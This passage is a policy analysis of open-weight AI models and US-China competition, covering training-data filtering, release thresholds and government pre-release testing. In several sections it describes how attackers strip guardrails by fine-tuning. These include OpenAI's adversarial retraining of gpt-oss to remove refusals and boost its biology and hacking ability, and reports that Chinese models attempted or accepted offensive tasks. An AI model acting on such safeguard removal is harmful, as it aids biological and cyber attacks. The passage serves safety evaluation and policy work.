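Hedlin concedes that users can remove an open model's guardrails and that developers have no "kill switch". He still thinks it would be a mistake for the United States to prohibit open models and leave the market to China. His argument, published as Xi Jinping began a visit to Washington in September 2026, has three steps:

1. American developers would create better safeguards for open models and spread them through new releases.
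2. Chinese models, which he considers more dangerous, would otherwise reach "every corner of the world", and American ones would take their place.
3. The United States and China would find it easier to agree on safety standards if both published leading open models.

He supports the first step by saying that the United States leads in safety research and has an enormous pool of talent and computing capacity. He also cites a count of 59 significant American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025. That count includes closed models, whose new safeguards cannot reach people who run models themselves.

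### Safeguards that survive modification

The first step depends on finding safeguards that users can't easily remove. The most promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Training a model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place, and users can get to it by removing the refusals.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did as well as an ordinary one on unrelated subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, roughly the length of 2,000 long books. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods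 that suppress knowledge after training.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts in the prompt, as an internet search tool might, the models could use them. Their models were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

Another approach confines dangerous knowledge to particular weights, which the developer deletes before release. Igor Shilov, Alex Cloud and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by training a small model on Wikipedia and removing what it had learned about biology. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard removal method. Amodei also sees promise in more recent work on modular training by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio.

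These methods suit biology better than hacking. A developer can leave papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data without making a coding assistant much worse, but a good programmer has to understand the errors that make software insecure. A model that lacked this knowledge would write worse code, and Hugging Face could not have used it to analyse the attack. Most current evidence of risk concerns hacking, where durable safeguards are least developed.

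Developers that filter may also lose customers, such as drug companies that want a model to know about viruses. Hedlin favours an advance market commitment of "tens of billions of dollars", which would pay only for open models that meet safety and performance standards. If models had to meet the safety standard after an attempt to strip their safeguards, developers would have a reason to use methods that the market doesn't reward.

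Good safeguards could spread without American models becoming popular, because researchers usually publish the methods and Chinese developers can copy them. Hedlin compares this to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. But a country with reactors has a strong reason to prevent accidents on its own soil, while an AI developer suffers little of the harm when a stranger misuses its weights.

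Chinese developers have shown some concern about the risk, however. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety testing and reserved its most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights. The delay did not produce strong safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks.

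### Market share and availability

Hedlin's second step assumes that the world becomes safer as fewer people use the more dangerous models. This is reasonable for accidents, such as an agent deleting a company's files or following instructions hidden in an email. The harm from these depends on which model the company runs, so every company that switches to a safer model reduces the total harm.

Deliberate misuse depends on what attackers can download. Suppose a million businesses and 100 criminals use Chinese open models, and a safer American model persuades 600,000 of the businesses to switch. The Chinese models lose more than half their users, but the 100 criminals have no reason to switch, because they use whichever model helps them most once its safeguards are removed. Releasing an American model cannot make the most dangerous one available less dangerous, and if the American model is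 stronger and easily modified, the criminals may switch to it too.

Amodei's objection to a ban therefore also applies to displacement. Either would change which models legitimate businesses use without taking published models away from anyone else.

Displacing Chinese models could still reduce misuse, mainly if their developers published fewer strong models after losing users abroad. Moonshot and Alibaba now want licence fees from large hosting companies, so losing those customers could make open releases less worthwhile. Attackers would then have to wait longer for the next model. Releases might not slow for years, though, and a developer with state support might keep publishing regardless. Competition could also push Chinese companies to publish better models sooner.

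Switching to American models might also deter casual misuse. Most people can't run the largest models at home, so they use whatever a hosting company offers. If hosts replaced GLM-5.3 with an American model and added their own filters, unskilled users would meet more refusals. A skilled attacker could still rent a server and load GLM-5.3. Nobody has measured how much misuse comes from each group, but the most damaging attacks are more likely to come from people willing to do that.

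Hedlin argues more convincingly that American restraint alone would do little good. If Washington prohibited American open models, criminals could still download GLM-5.3 and its successors. This is a good argument against a prohibition only in the United States, and it supports releasing American models that are no more dangerous than what is already public, but it doesn't show that releasing them would make attackers less capable.

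### An agreement with China

Reducing what attackers can download would depend mainly on developers withholding or securing future models, so Hedlin's third step is the most important of the three. He argues that the American and Chinese governments could accept comparable limits more easily if both countries published leading open models. If only China did, an American proposal for limits might look like a pretext for "kneecapping China's AI industry".

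The point about credibility is sound, though Meta's and Reflection's October releases have since given the United States open models of its own to restrict. Parity could also make agreement harder, because a country with a thriving open-model industry has more companies that would lose from limits and might campaign against them, as the July letter's signatories did.

The American and Chinese governments can also share an interest without having similar AI industries, as Amodei expects them to on biological weapons. Beijing is already moving to control the weights of its strongest models for its own reasons. Under the export rules it drafted in October 2026, developers would need a licence to send models like Kimi K3 abroad. If Beijing enforced those rules strictly and Washington had no equivalent, the most dangerous new model available for download might be American.

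An agreement limited to the two countries would not bind developers elsewhere, such as those in France and Abu Dhabi. It would be easy to detect a developer publishing weights in breach of the rules, because the weights would be public. Testing before release is also practical. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot put the weights online. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, but neither institute had the power to delay the release.

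## How Chinese releases affect American release thresholds

The institutes that tested Kimi K3 could not have stopped an American company from publishing its own model's weights either. Each American developer sets its own release threshold, the level of dangerous ability above which it keeps a model's weights private. An absolute threshold is fixed, for example at the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A relative threshold depends on what others have released, so it rises whenever anyone publishes a stronger open model.

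Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an American company with a relative threshold would in effect let Chinese companies set the limit on what it releases. Competition could then lead it to publish weights that it would otherwise keep private. American releases since 2025 show little sign of this, but few of them have seriously tested a threshold.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

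OpenAI documented its decision to publish gpt-oss in August 2025 unusually well. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) argue that refusal rates are the wrong measure because an attacker can retrain the model. They instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could and measured the resulting risk.

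The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing, who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. They first trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology tests with the help of a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. They did not publish the altered weights.

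According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company tested whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice real help in creating a known biological threat. It also tested whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general. OpenAI therefore applied both an absolute and a relative threshold to the release.

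The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below High, and with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the altered versions of gpt-oss performed.

| Tests | Compared with o3 | Compared with Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the other three | Generally ahead, but level with Kimi K2 on one test and within the margin of error of all three models on another |
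| Four biology tests run with SecureBio | About level | 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing |
| Hacking challenges and simulated networks | No better on any test | Not compared |

On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, partly because it had never refused those tasks. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as giving up too soon or wasting time on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological ability that open models already offered, without significantly advancing it.

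The comparison with Chinese models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI retrained only its own model, and the Chinese ones might have scored higher with the same retraining. But a better-equipped attacker might have made gpt-oss more dangerous than the researchers did. They acknowledge that their training material was small and contained no examples of previously unknown software flaws.

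OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology-related text in gpt-oss's training data, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. This result is discouraging for efforts to make open models safer by filtering their training data. However, the more thorough filtering in *Deep Ignorance* worked much better, so cutting the material by half may not be enough.

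Outsiders had a limited part in the study. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to reduce biological risks, ran its four tests jointly with OpenAI. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang gave feedback on the paper. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High. SecureBio could not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, two Chinese models that came out after it had finished its analysis and raised the standard of comparison before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

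Competition from DeepSeek seems to have helped persuade OpenAI to publish an open-weight model. It does not seem to have led the company to publish a more dangerous model than its rules allowed, because gpt-oss also passed the absolute test. OpenAI would have needed the relative test only if the model had reached the High threshold.

### What safety frameworks say about rivals

Several developers have reserved the right to loosen their rules in response to others. OpenAI did so in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that defines High and the safeguards a High model needs. OpenAI wrote that if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It attached four conditions:

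- It would rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed.
- It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It would judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The third condition would be easy to meet after a strong Chinese release, since an American model of equal ability might add little risk. The fourth is harder to meet with open weights, because users can strip out most safeguards and OpenAI would struggle to show that its open model was more protective in practice. The clause therefore makes it easier for OpenAI to loosen the rules on a closed model than to publish dangerous weights.

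Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme AI risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the document more generally, saying it was not "much of a commitment" and that its thresholds were moderately worrying, especially for hacking. OpenAI has since said the framework is the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment, which should at least let outsiders see whether it uses the clause.

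Google and Meta included related provisions in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers took similar steps. Meta reserved its highest risk level for models that would uniquely enable someone to cause a catastrophe. If a Chinese open model already enabled the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model did not meet that standard. Both companies have since revised their frameworks.

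### How a relative threshold can climb

Wallace and colleagues warn against judging releases only by the risk they add. A series of open releases could gradually reach a dangerous level of risk even if no single release raised it sharply, so they advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

A simple example shows how Chinese releases could raise American release thresholds. Suppose dangerous ability can be scored on one scale and the best open model stands at 100. American and Chinese developers take turns, and each is willing to publish anything up to 3 points above the best open model. The first release reaches 103, the second 106 and the fifth 115. For each release, the developer can truthfully claim that it added only 3 points. An absolute threshold of 105 would have allowed the first release and stopped the second.

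That works only if both sides keep to it. The table shows the best open model after each turn if only the Americans hold to 105. In one case, the Chinese developers still add 3 points to whatever is available. In the other, they publish at 106 and then 112 whatever the Americans do.

| Turn | Both sides add 3 points | Americans stop at 105, Chinese add 3 points | Americans stop at 105, Chinese follow their own schedule |
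|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (American) | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| 2 (Chinese) | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| 3 (American) | 109 | 106 | 106 |
| 4 (Chinese) | 112 | 109 | 112 |
| 5 (American) | 115 | 109 | 112 |

If Chinese developers build on the last release, American restraint leaves the best open model 6 points lower after five turns, and the difference keeps growing. If they follow their own schedule, the difference never exceeds 3 points and disappears with each Chinese release. The dispute over American thresholds is largely about which case is closer to the truth.

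The Americans could also adopt a rule that lets them match the best open model but not pass it. If the Chinese developers add 3 points each time, this ends at 106, lower than any result in the table, because the Americans never add a step of their own. Matching might also be enough to win users, given Lambert's finding that Western open models attract far more use than Chinese ones of equal performance. Matching would not satisfy Zuckerberg, who wants American open models to be the best in the world.

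Real risk does not rise evenly along this scale. A 3-point step might be harmless at one level and give a novice a working weapon at another. Scores are also imprecise. Wallace and colleagues found margins of error of several points on some of their tests, so a developer could pass the best open model without knowing it, or claim to have only matched it. Models with equal scores can also differ in other ways, such as how easy they are to run. Meta's Muse Spark Open needs a third as many desktop computers as Kimi K3, so more people could run it outside anyone's control.

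### Whether Chinese developers respond to American releases

Nobody appears to have studied whether Chinese laboratories decide what to publish based on American open models. The events of 2026 suggest that they mostly do not. For most of the year Chinese developers had no American open model to overtake, yet Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July and Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August.

Chinese laboratories compete with one another, which can raise the level of open models without any American help. In the model's terms, they can take several turns in a row. Epoch AI's finding that open models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average in 2026 also fits this account. If open releases follow the closed frontier at a fairly steady distance, American companies influence them mainly by building closed models, which Chinese developers can learn from and allegedly distil.

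This evidence can't show whether Chinese laboratories would have published even stronger models, or published them sooner, if an American rival had been ahead. They have used American open weights, as DeepSeek did with Llama. An American model that led the field would give them weights to study and distil, but one weaker than their own models would offer much less.

If Beijing refused licences under its draft export rules, the strongest Chinese open models would stop improving for foreign users, and American restraint would matter far more than it does now. American companies with relative thresholds could then raise the capability of open models by surpassing each other's releases.

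### The case for relative thresholds

Supporters of relative thresholds argue that an absolute threshold can hold back models for no benefit. If an American company withheld a model somewhat worse at hacking than GLM-5.3 because it exceeded a limit set in 2024, attackers could simply use GLM-5.3, but defenders and ordinary businesses would lose an American alternative. This argument does not justify releasing a model that is even slightly better at hacking than the best open one.

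The choice of threshold also affects the Manhattan Institute's proposal for scheduled open releases, which would cover only models that pass independent risk tests. Under an absolute standard, competitive models could no longer qualify once competing required exceeding the risk limit. A relative standard would still let them qualify, but only because the allowed risk would rise with that of Chinese models. Congress would have to choose a standard before it could know what the exchange was worth.

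### What Meta published and held back in 2026

Another reply to the critics is that American developers' thresholds have held in practice. OpenAI released gpt-oss only after finding that it was below its High capability threshold. Meta's decisions in 2026 also give some support, though the company had commercial reasons for them too.

When Meta launched Muse Spark in April, it said it had tested the model's abilities in scientific fields with both peaceful and harmful uses. It did so under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which sets out the threats it considers, how it tests for them and the thresholds for deployment. Meta did not publish the weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that on 10 August Meta promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks". Muse Spark Open arrived just over nine weeks later.

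Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because users can modify open weights and run them independently. Meta also said the model had passed release criteria derived from its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The extra work may explain the longer wait, although software companies often miss their own deadlines.

Muse Spark Open would probably have passed a relative test on general coding ability. Arab48 (2026) reports that it scored 76.4 on one programming test in Meta's own results, against 85 for Kimi K3, but did better than K3 on a test of choosing and using software tools. Coding scores are only a rough guide to danger and give no information about biology. Still, the release does not look more capable than the best Chinese models, so it would have added nothing to the climb in the worked model.

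Meta kept its stronger Wonder models closed, citing security as one reason. That decision is in tension with Zuckerberg's earlier suggestion on a podcast, reported by TechCentral.ie, that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta also sells access to Wonder, so it would have had a business reason to keep the model closed even if it were harmless.

Neither gpt-oss nor Muse Spark Open was a hard case. The choice would be harder if a Chinese laboratory published a model above an American company's absolute threshold and the American company had an equally capable model ready. The company would then have to either abandon its limit or keep to it even though the limit no longer prevented anything by itself. That may happen soon. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High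 capability.

### The White House exemption for open models

The US government could check American and Chinese models against a common standard before release, but its testing programme reportedly excludes open models. The programme began with President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order requires agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of hacking ability.

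The text does not mention open weights. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The exemption came later, in a private meeting with AI companies on 4 August, and the public evidence for it comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. They described it in different ways:

- The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report, says that officials told companies the government would not test their Chinese rivals' open models.
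- Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for open models made by American companies.
- CNN's *Open vs. closed: The debate shaping the future of AI* (2026) reports that the framework covers only the most powerful closed models and leaves out open ones "at least for now".

These accounts are compatible if the framework covers only closed American models. Xinhua's summary of the American coverage describes it that way, and adds that the government might review an open model later if its abilities improved sharply. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption the next day. The White House did not respond to CNN. By September it still had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*,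 so outsiders could not check the wording.

Exempting Chinese models does less harm than it might seem. A Chinese company had little reason to join a voluntary American programme, and the government can test any open model as soon as the weights are public. CAISI had already tested several. But the government does lose a regular chance to find dangerous abilities before criminals can download the models.

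The exemption probably matters more for American open models. Developers can't recall published weights, so testing before release is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, yet the framework reportedly exempts open models. Officials may have reasoned that open models trail closed ones by months, so reviewing closed models gives early warning of what open ones will soon be able to do. That would help the government prepare defences, but it would not stop a developer from publishing a model with an unexpected ability.

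The reports don't establish that competition with China was the reason, but there are signs that it mattered. In August Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the administration wanted to support American open models, which he thought had a "tremendous role" to play. Testing those models but not Chinese ones would have put American developers at a disadvantage, however small. The Straits Times describes the outcome as a setback for Dario Amodei, who wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

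Other officials seem to want broader coverage. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*), but did not say which companies were taking part. Companies don't have to disclose whether they submitted a model or what the government found, although Sam Altman has said that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra. Meta could therefore have asked for a review of Muse Spark Open without telling the public.

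### Proposals for independent tests before release

Amodei and the Manhattan Institute both want someone other than the developer to test models before release. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has instead proposed an independent agency that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The agency could apply one threshold to every American developer, so none would lose customers to a less cautious American rival. But it would have no authority over Moonshot or Zhipu, and its members would probably press for a relative standard whenever a Chinese release overtook their models.

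The administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October, has until 1 February 2027 to recommend how the government should oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering mandatory incident reports. Its head, Jay Clayton, says that companies are responsible if their AI products hack a website. That principle is simple to apply when the developer runs the model, but it is much less clear who should answer for an attack by a modified copy of an open model that a stranger runs on a private server. Clayton has warned that people can use open models for "nefarious" purposes once developers release them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*.

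The European Union's AI Act already has a rule that doesn't depend on what rivals have published. Developers of genuinely open-source models can skip some documentation duties unless a model poses what the law calls systemic risk. In that case, TechCentral.ie explains, all the requirements apply whatever the licence, and the European Commission can require an assessment before release. Meta has refused to sign the code of conduct that goes with the law. The rule also covers Chinese companies that offer models in Europe, although officials would find it hard to stop Europeans from downloading weights published elsewhere.

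For developers to use relative thresholds honestly, independent testers would need to publish their findings. A developer that wants to release a model benefits from finding that existing open models are already dangerous, because its own then looks harmless by comparison. A public body with no model to sell could regularly measure the best open models and give everyone the same baseline. CAISI was beginning to do this with its reports on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot.

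The centre has since stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. Former officials say the administration recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and OpenAI is among those who have asked policymakers to increase it.
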